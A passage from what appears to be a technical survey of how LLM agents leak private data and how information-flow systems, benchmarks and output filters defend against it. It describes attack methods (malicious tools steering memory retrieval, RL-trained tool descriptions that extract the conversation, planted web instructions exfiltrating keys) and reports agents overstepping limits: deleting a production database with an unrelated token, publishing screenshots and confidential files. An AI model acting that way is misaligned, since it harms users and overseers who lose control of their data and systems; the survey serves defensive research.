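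Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. They found gaps where data could lose its label, some of them at the boundary between the tracked program and the ordinary code around it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python's flexible features, which make it hard to guarantee where information goes, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

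Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated workplace tasks with planted attacks. They ran each task three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, completion fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. This is a small set of tasks, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but they also cite a separate test on messaging tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

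The policies added little security on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs without them and in none of 588 with them. In about two thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan written in advance, so separating the two models was enough to stop it. The policies matter more when the plan already includes the tool the attacker wants.

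The rival system, Randori, completed 75% of the runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs against it succeeded. Randori's planning model can mark certain data as trusted in advance, such as the contents of a file the user named, and both successful attacks replaced the contents of such a file. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that Randori's interpreter tracks labels correctly, but no proof can establish that data should have been marked as trusted.

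### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

A plan written in advance does not suit a request such as "do the tasks due today in my to-do list", because the next step depends on what the list contains. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses an ordinary agent loop and lets the planning model read a tool result if it doesn't make the context's label stricter. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name to refer to it by.

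The model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or it can open the variable and accept the stricter label. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The steps are:

1. FIDES fetches the e-mails and hides them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no to whether they contain a request.
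3. The planning model opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, a quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The label on the answer in step 2 also records that it can only be yes or no, and a policy may allow such short answers where it would block free text. This works well against injected instructions but is less suitable for keeping data secret, because a yes or no is enough to reveal the shop's fraud flag.

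FIDES treats the user, the models, the system messages and the tool descriptions as trusted, and it relies on correct labels. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the software stops secret data from passing directly into anything an outsider can observe. The guarantee does not cover implicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the secret data from the agent's decisions. It also does not cover signals such as timing and the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would also rule out implicit flows, but concluded that it would in effect forbid any tool call visible to an outsider after the agent had read something secret.

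By default, FIDES doesn't check replies to the user, because it is designed to protect the user. In the shop, the user is the customer, who must not learn the fraud flag, so a developer would have to add a check on every reply.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with labels and checks | FIDES, with labels and checks |
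|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column measures label creep. Once the agent reads an untrusted document, the software refuses most of what the agent tries to do. Hiding documents in variables recovers part of the loss. The travel tasks are an exception. Their policies allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model at the time.

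The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. These tests are better evidence about injection than about privacy, because FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, whether or not it was private. The planning model could therefore read confidential text, and only the check before each tool call protected that text.

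### An environment that doesn't trust the model

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planning model. In April 2026, Stanley, Verma and colleagues proposed a system for personal assistants that trusts neither the model nor the company that provides it. They described the system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. To check in for a flight, for example, a user writes a request without personal details. The model writes a plan that refers to "date of birth" or "passport number" by name, and GAAP's interpreter looks up the values in a private database on the user's side.

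GAAP labels each value with the names of the private items that went into it. A second database stores the user's decisions about which outside party may receive which item. If a value derives from items *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, GAAP sends it to party *r* only if the user has permitted *r* to receive every one of them, which is the intersection rule again. When the database has no decision for an item and a party, GAAP pauses to ask the user and normally stores the answer.

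GAAP also tracks private data that comes back after being disclosed. After the check-in, the user may ask the agent to e-mail the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation could include the passport number, but an agent that tracked only the current task would have no record of that. GAAP logs everything it discloses, so it labels the airline's reply with the items the airline received earlier and asks the user before sending the reply to the friend. Descriptions of each tool refine these labels by specifying, for example, that an e-mail reaches its addressee, or that a food delivery service returns the list of dishes but never the password.

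GAAP guarantees that a tool call can disclose private data only to parties the user has approved, even if the model is malicious or an attacker wrote its prompt. It also tracks implicit flows. If GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with an error message that carries its own label, so an attacker can't use the refusal as a signal. The guarantee assumes that GAAP's own code, the tool descriptions and the user's decisions can be trusted.

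GAAP doesn't protect details that users type into their requests, or the timing and order of those requests. It also protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction could still make the agent cancel a flight if the cancellation disclosed nothing new.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked all of them. Against an unprotected agent, each of the seven succeeded on at least some tasks, and five still did when another model judged every tool call. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require more improvisation. Stanley and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL, which has to plan everything in advance, completes none of the AgentDyn tasks.

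On these two benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. The results therefore measure how much working through plans hurts performance, but not how much a user's refusals would. GAAP also took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, and running both benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25, mainly because the model wrote long plans with branches that never ran.

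### Who writes the rules, and who answers the questions?

All three systems enforce rules that somebody has to supply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why supplying them is harder for agents than for phone apps. An app's developer knows what it does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent receives its task as a sentence from the user. If a user says "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. A model could work out the new rules, but by then its context may contain text from an attacker, and clearing the context would discard what the agent had learned.

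Labels also take work to assign correctly. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues derived an e-mail's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. A label that is too strict blocks useful work, and one that is too loose lets the software release private data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists information tracking and the generation of least-privilege policies among the mechanisms that could stop a large fraction of attacks, but only after researchers solve the remaining problems with them.

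This objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant but fairly weak for the shop. The shop's data sits in database columns with known meanings, its recipients are customers, employees and one carrier, and its developers have already decided what each of them may see. Turning those decisions into labels would take perhaps a day, plus some upkeep when somebody adds a column. A general-purpose assistant has no such decisions to start from, so GAAP asks the user to make them. Its questions are useful only if someone has described each service's tools, which its developers report takes only minutes. Without that description, GAAP would ask whether the user wants to share the whole file system with everyone the e-mail service can reach.

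Frequent approval requests can lead people to approve them without reading. Many agents already ask before every important action, so the number of requests a tracking system makes should be compared with theirs. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how many approvals different agents would need on the AgentDojo tasks those agents completed. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that follows the policies. The table gives their results with the model o3-mini.

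| Agent | Approvals needed across the benchmark | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent, but asks only when labels don't settle the matter | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels thus considerably reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Nobody has shown that people answer the remaining questions more carefully. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that a person would judge each one correctly.

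Prudentia can also replace many approvals with one. For example, if a trusted colleague's e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent for private data because whether it is right to reveal something depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia therefore prompts the user about each disclosure that its policies don't allow.

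GAAP, by contrast, remembers permissions. In a run of 100 tasks, this cut the number of questions it asked from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, although 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20, which favours a system that remembers. One early task needed 57 answers without stored permissions and 7 with them. However, a permission granted carelessly stays in force until the user revokes it. If a user once let the agent send a passport number to an airline, a hijacked agent could send it there again a month later for a reason the user would have refused. GAAP offers a "just once" option for such cases, but a user who always chooses it has to answer every question.

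## When does data leak although it was left out?

A user who wants to return a pair of headphones might give a web agent the product's name, the date of purchase and the reason for the return, but leave out the rest of the order history and the payment details. The agent can still open both because it works in a browser that is logged in to the user's account.

The authorised scope of a task is the set of data sources the agent is permitted to use, here the three facts. The reachable scope is everything the agent can open, permitted or not, and here it includes the whole account. Leaving data out of the request narrows only the authorised scope. The guarantee from information theory holds only if a secret is independent of everything the model and its tools can reach, so it doesn't cover a payment record that the user merely didn't mention.

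### A form that asks for one field too many

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what web agents do when a form has a field for information the user has not supplied. The agent has a set of authorised sources but can also open more sensitive ones. An information gap arises when the value for a field is in the more sensitive sources but not in the authorised ones. The agent can leave the field blank, ask the user, or look for the value in the more sensitive sources.

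The attacker in this study is the website's operator, who controls the form's fields, help text and error messages. The operator uses no prompt injection, and the agent keeps working on the user's task throughout. The agent first opens sources in *H* to find the missing value, and whatever else it reads there stays in its context. It then reaches optional fields whose help text presents extra details as useful, and fills them in from what it has just read.

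The researchers built four tasks with invented data: applying for a job, returning a purchase, booking travel and completing a medical intake form. For each task, they wrote a summary with everything the task needed except one field. They tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) and six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer versions have since replaced. The central test had 640 runs, ten per combination.

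For each completed run, they scored the disclosure of the user's own data as

score = (*B* + *V*) / 2

where *B* is the share of sensitive categories that ended up in the form, and *V* is the same share with more sensitive categories counting for more. A second score gives the share of other people's details that the agent disclosed, such as those of a job applicant's referees or a traveller's companions. The averages across the frameworks were 36.2% and 38.6%, hence the paper's figure of about 37% for unauthorised disclosure.

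That figure measures how much an average completed run leaked, not how many runs leaked. Agents completed 41.1% of all runs, but only 10.3% of all runs were completed without any unauthorised disclosure, so about three quarters of the completed runs leaked something.

The definition of unauthorised covers every optional field, so an agent that names a family contact on a medical form has broken the policy, although many patients would have named one themselves. It doesn't cover the value of a required field, even if the agent took that value from a source it had not been given.

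Leakage differed a lot between frameworks. DoBrowser's average leakage scores for the user's own data were between 66% and 79% on every task except the job application. Agent-E scored 0% to 11% on three of the four tasks, but it completed only 10% to 20% of its runs, so it often failed before it could leak anything.

### Was it the missing field or the help text?

In another test, the researchers gave agents all the task materials, so no field was missing, and compared a plain form with one whose help text encouraged extra details. The table shows the results for the product return with BrowserUse.

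| Model | Disclosure score, plain form | Disclosure score, persuasive form | Runs completed on the persuasive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 91.9% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 85.8% | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24.0% | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 1 of 10 |

The two most capable agents on this task leaked by far the most, and two of the results showing no leaks come from only one or two completed runs. In the job application, Sonnet 4.6 refused to continue in four of ten runs after detecting sensitive personal information in the materials.

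Cheong and colleagues call the information gap the primary driver of disclosure. On the persuasive form, supplying the missing field reduced the share of completed runs that disclosed something from about 75% to 47%. But in a separate test with a complete summary and a plain form, none of the completed runs disclosed anything. If the two tests are comparable, the help text alone raised the share from zero to about 47%, a larger increase than the missing field caused. The researchers didn't test a plain form with a missing field, so it is unclear how often an honest website that asks for too much would cause a leak.

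An agent sometimes makes up a missing value instead of looking for it in other sources. In the job application, the missing field was an e-mail address, and Haiku 4.5 and both Gemini 2.5 models invented one in every run. Nothing leaked, but the runs counted as failures because the address was wrong. A real employer's form would probably have accepted it, and the employer's reply would have gone to somebody else.

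The pattern reversed in the travel task, where several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. Agents that had everything they needed also filled in optional fields, while agents that lacked a field filled in only the minimum.

### Telling the agent to stay within its scope

The researchers also tried imposing least privilege through instructions. In a document, they listed the sources the agent could open and the fields it could submit, and told it to leave any other field blank. According to the paper's introduction, disclosure still occurred in 77% of completed tasks, and task success fell to 30%.

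The 77% figure conflicts with the detailed results, in which 29.8% of runs succeeded and 23.3% succeeded without unauthorised disclosure. On those numbers, about 22% of the successful runs leaked data. The 77% seems to be the share of all runs that either failed or leaked, and most of those failed. The instruction therefore worked better than the introduction suggests, cutting the share of successful runs that leaked from about three quarters to about a fifth.

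The instruction lowered the success rate, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives the rate without the instruction as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another. Part of the drop reflects intended behavior, because an agent that obeyed the instruction and left a required field blank was counted as having failed.

The effect also depended on the task. In the medical task, the instruction ended disclosure. For product returns, it raised the share of clean successes from 21.7% to 56.7%, mostly by keeping agents away from pages they did not need to open. In the travel task, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and failed every time. In the job application, Sonnet's disclosure score stayed at around 43% whatever the instruction.

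Many agents that stopped submitting sensitive data still opened the sources that held it. This put the medical records in their context, where a later prompt injection could extract them.

### Checking the form before it leaves

Cheong and colleagues propose a check between the agent and the website. A separate model, GPT-5.5, receives the user's summary and the completed form, and clears every optional field whose content it cannot derive from the summary. Because this check compares the form with what the user supplied, it can catch details that nobody thought to forbid. An output filter that searches for forbidden values can miss them.

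With BrowserUse and three models, the check lowered the average score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2%, and for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success stayed at 65%, but it could hardly have changed, because it depends only on required fields and the check never touches those.

The exemption for required fields is also the check's main weakness. GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title that weren't in the summary into a required field for professional experience, and the check let them through. The website's operator decides which fields are required, so one who knew about the check could make them all required. On a hostile site, the page's own scripts can also read a field as soon as the agent fills it in. A safer design would check each value before the agent types it. Because the check acts at the end, it also does nothing about sensitive material already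 in the agent's context.

### Does this refute data minimisation?

The paper concludes that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. Whether the tests support this depends on what counts as applying them. In the tests, the user told the agent to start with the summary, but gave it the address of the folder or website that also held the sensitive records. The software let the agent open everything there, so the data available to it had not been minimised.

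Cheong and colleagues also include AirGapAgent among the designs that leave open what data the model can reach. That seems unfair, because the model that talks to outsiders can reach only the data the minimiser selected.

Their objection is stronger in practice. An agent needs the user's login to return a purchase, and a typical shop's login opens the whole account. A user can't share one order and withhold the payment page unless someone builds a way to do it, such as a browser that blocks every account page except the return form. The invented shop's assistant avoids the problem because its developers control both the assistant and the shop's systems, so it has no other record to search when it lacks a fact.

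Limiting the sources an agent can reach also means that it has to stop and ask when it can't find a required value. Users can't prevent this by preparing better summaries, because a website can always add another field. The researchers name control over source access as the next step but did not test it, so nobody knows how many of their tasks would have stalled.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against minimisation that exists only as an instruction or a tidy summary, but not against minimisation that software enforces.

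### Coding agents that go looking

The same problem is worse for programmers who use coding agents. As Heaton (2026) explains in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, a coding agent on a laptop has no account of its own and runs with its user's access. It can reach every file the programmer can open, and often the keys to live systems.

*"I leaked secrets"* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep keys in them. The account probably comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that TechRadar names in the article's tags, but this is unconfirmed, and a single case can't show how common such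 leaks are. The case does have the structure of an information gap, because a needed value was missing from the expected place and the agent searched everywhere else it could.

Another agent did more damage in April 2026. According to GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed keys, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment belonging to the software company PocketOS. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent destroyed data rather than disclosing it, but it could do so only because it had access to a token unrelated to its task.

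An agent's reachable scope can also include places where it can put data. *PixelLeak*, by researchers at the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had published on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the cause to GitHub's command-line tool, which could not attach a picture to a proposed code change. When asked for before-and-after screenshots, agents created new public repositories, uploaded the images there and linked to them. The agents were allowed to see the screenshots, but nobody had intended them to be able to create public repositories. Removing that permission would have stopped them from publishing the images this way.

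Software can limit what data a coding agent can reach. *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* (2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, that controls which environment variables the agent's commands receive. In "core" mode, the commands receive only four basic variables, such as the location of the user's home folder, and no keys, so an agent that listed every variable would find nothing sensitive to leak.

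Data kept out of a model's context can still leak through copies that the application saves to disk. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Codex CLI was saving all but two of the user's environment variables to a plaintext file that the agent and its plugins could read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar fault. When users approved a command and chose not to be asked again, it saved the command to a settings file, along with any passwords the command contained. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Another 1,160 were in shared settings, older versions of files and saved chat transcripts.

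Products like these are common. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested agents for six months and typically found secrets exposed to them in plaintext. Attackers can exploit the same wide scope. Heaton describes a test in which the security firm Adversa AI planted instructions on a web page for GitHub's Copilot agent to read, and a file of production keys reached the firm's server 28 seconds later. The attack worked on one model in half of the attempts, while two other models refused the instructions.

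### Memory that reaches every tool

Long-term memory adds data to a task without the user or the developer having chosen it. Products that serve many people usually isolate memory by user, tying each record to an identifier so that Alice's requests cannot retrieve Bob's records. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolated but Exposed* that this doesn't stop Bob's own agent from retrieving his records and passing them to a tool. For instance, when Bob asks his agent to book a medical appointment, it may send his health conditions from memory to the booking service, even if the service did nothing to obtain them.

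The researchers asked how much a malicious tool could collect on purpose. In the kind of agent they studied, code searches the memory automatically at every step, using the latest text the agent has received:

retrieved(*x*) = the *k* records *d* for which the distance between *e*(*x*) and *e*(*d*) is smallest

where *e* turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. At the first step *x* is the user's request, but after a tool call it is the tool's reply. Whoever writes the reply therefore influences which memories enter the context next, and the agent may include them in its following call to the same tool.

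Agent frameworks commonly limit each request to 5 to 20 tool calls, but the attack gets around this limit because the agent's memory also stores what tools return. Text planted there can restart the extraction during a later request, even in a new session.

In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80.0% of the stored records when users could trigger the malicious tool without limit, and 47.0% when they triggered it only 20 times. The attack works only if a user's agent has the attacker's tool installed and searches its memory automatically. The researchers say that ChatGPT's memory and several other products search automatically. The attacker needs no access to the model or the database, and can also match the records to named users if people log in to the tool with an account.

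A developer could have code search the memory using only the user's request, so that the tool couldn't influence what is retrieved. The agent might still pass the retrieved memories to the tool. An information-flow check on each tool call would block this, because the tool's operator isn't permitted to read the user's memories.

### Tools that ask for the context

A malicious tool can also obtain the conversation itself. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this: the agent must choose the malicious tool, it must put its context into the tool's inputs, and the tool's code must send those inputs to the attacker. Earlier attacks concentrated on the first and third conditions. *ContextLeak* addresses the second, using only the tool's name and description.

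Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the tool descriptions. For each attempt, they showed the tool to a copy of the target agent with an invented user and conversation. The score rose if the agent chose the tool and if the inputs it passed closely matched the context. The best descriptions presented the information as something the tool needed to work correctly, and gave no suspicious orders.

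The attack obtained users' prompts, their conversation history and lists of their installed tools. It outperformed six existing attacks that the researchers had adapted for the purpose, and it still worked when the real users' conversations differed from the invented ones or the agent ran on a different model. The victim has to install the tool, but anyone can publish one on the public platforms where users find them.

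File permissions and encryption protect stored data, but they don't help here because the tool never opens a file. The agent already has the context and writes it into the request. Scanners that look for malicious instructions in tool descriptions were insufficient because the descriptions contained no overt instructions. Training the model to avoid suspicious tools made it worse at choosing legitimate ones.

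Minimisers for tool calls have a related weakness. ToolMinimize relies on the tool's description, which the attacker writes in this attack. A fixed input format enforced by the developer's code is more dependable. If the code allows a weather tool only one input, a city name from a list, the agent can't send a conversation through it, whatever the attacker writes in the description. Tools that must accept free text, such as translators, can't be restricted this way.

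### Working out what was removed

Even when the data is inaccessible, an observer can sometimes infer it from what remains. Jia and colleagues note that a list of installed tools may expose a person's interests, work or affiliations.

Suppose a personal assistant has access to its user's calendar, from which a developer has removed every diagnosis. The calendar still shows the name of a kidney clinic and four-hour appointments every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. That schedule is usual for dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure.

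An invented example shows how the clues combine. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are patients of the kidney clinic, and 100 of those are on dialysis. Ninety of the dialysis patients have the three-day pattern. Another 2,000 people in the town have it for other reasons, such as part-time jobs or evening classes, but only one of those 2,000 attends the kidney clinic at those times.

| What the observer knows | People who fit | Of these, on dialysis | Chance that the user is on dialysis |
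|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| The clinic's name | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| The times, but not the place | 2,090 | 90 | 4.3% |
| Both | 91 | 90 | 98.9% |

Kidney failure is unlikely given either detail alone but nearly certain given both, even though the term appears nowhere in the context. A developer who reviewed the fields one at a time might reasonably have approved both.

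As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, deleting the name of the condition is not enough. The developer also has to consider what the remaining fields reveal together and when combined with what the recipient already knows, such as where the user lives or what the assistant told the recipient last week.

How much information can safely remain depends on the task. To arrange a meeting, the assistant needs to know only when the user is free. Code can read the calendar and offer the other person three open slots without revealing the place or the weekly pattern of the user's appointments. But if the assistant books a taxi to the clinic, a handle can keep the address out of the model's context but not from the taxi company, which has to know where to drive. After a few weeks of trips every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the company could infer that the user is probably receiving regular treatment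 there.

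## What protects data that the model has to see?

A language model often can't do a task without seeing the sensitive data. For example, a patient might ask an assistant to turn ten years of letters and test results into a two-page summary for a new cardiologist. Replacing the records with handles wouldn't work, because the model has to identify details such as a drug that a doctor stopped after a bad reaction, or a scan from last year that contradicts an earlier one. Answering personal mail also requires the model to read the contents.

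A developer can still separate some of the work. If the patient's employer asks when she will be back, the developer can use a model call that receives only the return date. But her sister may send one e-mail asking about the diagnosis, a family holiday and a cousin's divorce, with four relatives copied in. The model then has to decide what each of them should learn.

### When is it proper to pass something on?

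Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is one way to describe that judgement. It gives each flow of information five parameters. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which people share it). A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

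| | Diagnosis to the cardiologist | Diagnosis to the employer | Return date to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's assistant | The patient's assistant | The patient's assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager | Her manager |
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | A heart condition | A heart condition | A date |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | None that she agreed to | To plan the work rota |
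| Proper? | Yes | No | Yes |

The diagnosis is the same in the first two columns, so a list of sensitive data would not distinguish them. Information-flow labels could, but nobody has written them for a mailbox. The theory also doesn't settle every case, because people disagree about norms, and some patients would happily tell their manager about the heart condition.

### How often agents overshare when nobody attacks them

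Researchers have tested this judgement with ordinary requests, where the only danger is that the model discloses too much. In PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, a model received the record of an agent's work so far and wrote the final action, such as an e-mail. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when told to protect privacy. In AgentDAM (2025), agents carried out straightforward tasks on harmless simulated websites and often used or disclosed private data that the tasks didn't need.

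CIMemories, from late 2025, tested assistants with long-term memory. Its invented users each have more than 100 personal attributes, and an attribute that one task requires may be improper to disclose in another. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld. GPT-5 disclosed 0.1% in a single task, but over 40 tasks the share that had leaked at least once rose to 9.6%. Running each prompt five times raised that share to 25.1%.

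Staab and colleagues built a benchmark, PrivacyBench, to study how such errors build up. It has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving e-mail, calendars and notes, with new messages arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list of the people who may know it, which the agent never sees and has to infer from the social setting. In one sequence, a plant sitter should receive the door code and the care guide but nothing else about the household.

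Six models, given no privacy instruction, got through 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks without a detected leak. If each task had an independent 89.5% chance of passing, a sequence of six would pass about 51% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 52.9% of sequences, and the worst, Kimi K2, passed 13.0%. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened in tasks where the agent also did what the user wanted, so a user who only checks that the job is done will not notice them. The researchers deliberately put protected facts next to material the agent had to forward, so ordinary mail should produce fewer leaks.

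*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, uses newer models. It covers 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent tells the hiring manager what it found in a confidential background check. To avoid counting harmless disclosures, the researchers treated a detail as protected only if a language model always judged its disclosure inappropriate when playing three characters, who ranged from very private to unconcerned about privacy. Every task could be done without the protected details. The table shows selected results, in percent.

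| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9 | 45.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4 | 79.3 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 |
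| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative, and it shows that the software around a model also affects how often it leaks. Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

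Gemini 3.8 Flash was safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro on PrivacyBench but less safe on AgentCIScope. This may be partly because Gemini models wrote and judged the PrivacyBench tasks, but the two benchmarks also use different kinds of tasks. One such ranking isn't enough to justify a developer's choice of model. In a much smaller test by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), none of the three agents handled all 12 everyday tasks both correctly and safely, which is consistent with the results of the larger tests.

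### Cyberhaven's publishing test

In November 2026 the data-security company Cyberhaven reported that agents had disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The agents had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance, using source material that included customer data and board papers marked confidential, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). The five models were versions of DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1, according to the Taiwanese news report *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (商傳媒, 2026).

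The three models with downloadable weights disclosed something in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those they made entire confidential files public. The other two models disclosed something in 30 of 40 runs. The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research on the same gap between what models judge proper and what they do.

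Cyberhaven (2026) benefits from an alarming result because it had launched a product for securing agents' data earlier the same month, although it didn't include the product in the test. Software classified the outcomes, and people reviewed 29 of the runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29. The 87% applies to one task at one invented company, where the agent could both read confidential files and publish publicly. A company could give those two abilities to separate agents and have a person choose which figures pass between them.

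### Training models to follow access rules

If a model must see data that only some readers are allowed to see, its developer can give it the access rules and train it to apply them. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) call this ability sensitivity awareness in *ACCESS DENIED INC*. They argue that filtering documents by the reader's permissions isn't enough, because one personnel file may contain both an office address and a performance review. A filter that works on whole files must either withhold the address or expose the review. Even if the filter removes only the review, a model may be able to infer its contents from other passages.

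Fazlija and colleagues' benchmark uses an invented company's staff database. For each question, the model receives the record of the employee in question, five other records and the access rules. Its answer counts as correct, a leak, a wrongful refusal, or an error such as an invented salary. The tested models applied the rules imperfectly. But the benchmark measures how well models obey rules in a prompt, so it provides little evidence of how much training would help. Its data is also in a table, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary database controls could protect it. The results are still useful as a warning, because a model that fails to protect data in a table will probably do worse with a mailbox.

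One trained system, SudoLM, gives sensitive answers only if the system prompt contains a fixed key. This works for two groups of users, but a hospital or a large company has many more. Another approach rewards a model during training for disclosing only what suits the context. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes work by Lan and colleagues in which this approach substantially reduced improper disclosure while preserving task performance.

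Training of this kind can prevent the ordinary mistake of including a detail in a message when the model has enough information to recognize that it doesn't belong there. It doesn't enable the model to verify who is asking, and as with training on the instruction hierarchy, a persistent attacker may still get past it. Fazlija and colleagues say that sensitivity awareness should complement authentication and access controls, not replace them.

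### Filters on the output

The simplest output filters look for patterns such as card numbers, and suit data that almost no recipient should get. They take little compute and check every message, including those in which the model has made a bad mistake.

But models already protect these data best. In AgentCIScope, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. No pattern separates a preference that a hotel needs from one that it shouldn't learn. *NeuroFilter* (2026) argues more generally that searching for identifiers doesn't match how agents fail, because the same data can be proper for one recipient and improper for another.

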